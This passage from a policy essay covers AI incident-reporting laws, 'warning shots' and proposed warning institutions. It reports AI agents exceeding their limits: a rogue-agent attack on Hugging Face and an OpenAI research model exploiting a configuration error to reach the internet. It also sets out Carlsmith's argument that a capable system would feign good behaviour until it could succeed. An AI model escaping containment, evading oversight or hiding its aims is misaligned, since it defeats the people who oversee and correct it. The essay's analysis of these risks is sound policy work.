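Zegart's case for reform rests on the claim that agencies had signs of danger but did not pass them on. The Medicare case fits this claim well, since OpenAI had evidence that the Australian government lacked. The natural remedy is a duty to report, which several governments have adopted or planned.

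| Government | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| United States | Control incidents and near-misses, under voluntary guidance | None in law, though a White House task force has demanded immediate disclosure |
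| Australia, planned | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | Not yet set |

These duties would have covered few incidents in 2026. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI reported that attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether European law required a report, because the attack did not kill anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously harm property.

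The laws mostly define an incident by the harm it causes, which suits compensation better than warning. The American guidance of October 2026 comes closer to what a warning system needs. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and getting past its task limits or human oversight by doing so. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Under the guidance, developers can also report near-misses, and they should preserve evidence and find the root cause before restarting a system.

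Australia may make such reporting compulsory. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare intrusion and plans a law and a regulator next year (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). For now, the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting requirements and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

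Betts's reasoning suggests that the remedy will create a new problem, and Hoefer identifies one. A candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. The Australian review also suggests making it a criminal offence for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. That would encourage companies to test more carefully, but also to write less down.

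A reformist could reply that the law can separate the two purposes, for example by limiting the use of near-miss reports in court if companies file them promptly, while punishing companies that conceal incidents. This would sometimes protect a careless company, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of learning about a fault months earlier, particularly if a competitor's systems have the same fault.

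Better reporting and tighter security will not stop every incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone will not prevent similar attacks as agents become more capable. This supports the claim, which reformers also accept, that some failure will eventually happen.

### Warning shots

People who study AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an early, limited harm that reveals a much larger danger. Many hope a warning shot will persuade governments to act in time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives reasons to expect either too few warning shots or too little response to them.

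A capable system with harmful aims would have reason to behave well until it expected to succeed, so the most dangerous systems may not cause small harms first. If capabilities grow quickly, a very large harm may also come soon after the first limited one. After a warning shot, developers may train away the behaviour they saw without removing its cause. As long as developers compete, each has a reason to carry on even if all of them would prefer to stop.

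The Hugging Face attack counts as a warning shot because it revealed something about agents that could matter far more in stronger models. It also led to an outside investigation, pauses in training and new official guidance. To that extent, events have gone better than Carlsmith's argument might suggest. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters when the reports came out.

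His worry about shallow fixes has some support. In September, two months after the attack, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and has since barred internet access during training of its most advanced models. METR and Redwood had not verified the company's repairs to the separate weaknesses they found. Nobody yet knows whether these measures address the reasons agents exceed their limits or only close the routes they have used so far.

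Whether to prioritise warning or response depends partly on which is scarcer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning shot would precede 70 per cent of AI catastrophes, and that governments and developers would respond well enough to prevent the catastrophe after 40 per cent of warning shots. They would then prevent 28 per cent of catastrophes. A warning shot before every catastrophe would raise that to 40 per cent, whereas responding well to 80 per cent of the original warning shots would raise it to 56 per cent. On these figures, it is better to prepare responses now than to hope for clearer warnings.

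### Proposals for AI warning institutions

The former CISA head proposes a federal AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would examine incidents, near-misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign developers. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation for the signs is, and what the government should do if it were true. A classified assessment would then go to one White House official, who could order tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. The council would need no new agency or law.

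Giving one official the responsibility to act is the best part of the plan, because it meets Wirtz's condition that leaders know a warning is theirs to deal with. The weekly search for a dangerous story is riskier because it would produce 52 a year, nearly all about things that will not happen, so the council would need to attach a probability to each. The companies' representatives would also be judging evidence about their own products. The White House task force has taken a smaller step by asking a senior defence official to design a process for companies to report incidents.

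Other proposals would have governments treat the trend in AI test scores as strategic intelligence. An independent body would track the scores, and the government would decide in advance how to respond when they reached each level of capability. This is close to Grabo's indicator method, and it would give notice before any incident occurred. But the trackers may follow the wrong measure. Langan Riekhof and Lin explain that American export controls denied Chinese developers the best chips, so engineers at DeepSeek tailored their software to the hardware they had. Anyone who measured China's progress by its supply of advanced chips would have been falsely reassured. Officials would have learned more from frequent conversations with AI researchers.

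Langan Riekhof and Lin think surprise cannot be eliminated, so they pair better foresight with preparation. They want governments to rehearse response plans and agree on rules for a technology before it matures. They would also give decision makers a permanent devil's advocate to make them prepare for events that seem unlikely. After a surprise, reviewers would ask why policymakers had not prepared, as well as why analysts had not warned them.

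The two sides would judge these ideas differently.

| Proposal | A follower of Betts | A reformist |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly risks council | Officials will tire of worst cases, and the meeting will become routine | Regular contact and one responsible official remove the delays seen in the Medicare case |
| Tracking capability trends | Scores show that danger is growing but not when it will arrive, so leaders can always wait | Responses fixed in advance leave less room to wait |
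| Devil's advocate for policymakers | Leaders will discount objections that they know are part of the job | The advocate can ask for a contingency plan without having to win the argument |
| Rehearsed response plans | Worth having, since warning will sometimes fail | Worth having, and rehearsals also expose faults in the warning system |
| Reviews of policymakers' decisions | Leaders control the reviews and will protect themselves | A published record makes it harder to blame the analysts alone |

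Response plans look like the safest investment because both sides have reason to support them. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers is better off after an attack by an AI agent, a criminal or a foreign state, and its managers do not have to decide which is most likely.

A devil's advocate has a better chance of succeeding here than in the case Betts criticized, where the advocate tries to change what leaders believe. An advocate who asks only for a cheap plan can succeed even if leaders still believe the event will not happen.

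Reviews of policymakers are harder to get, as Netanyahu's refusal to set up a state commission showed. But the Medicare case suggests that a legislature can uncover some of what happened without a full inquiry. At one senator's request, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They show that OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and that another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.
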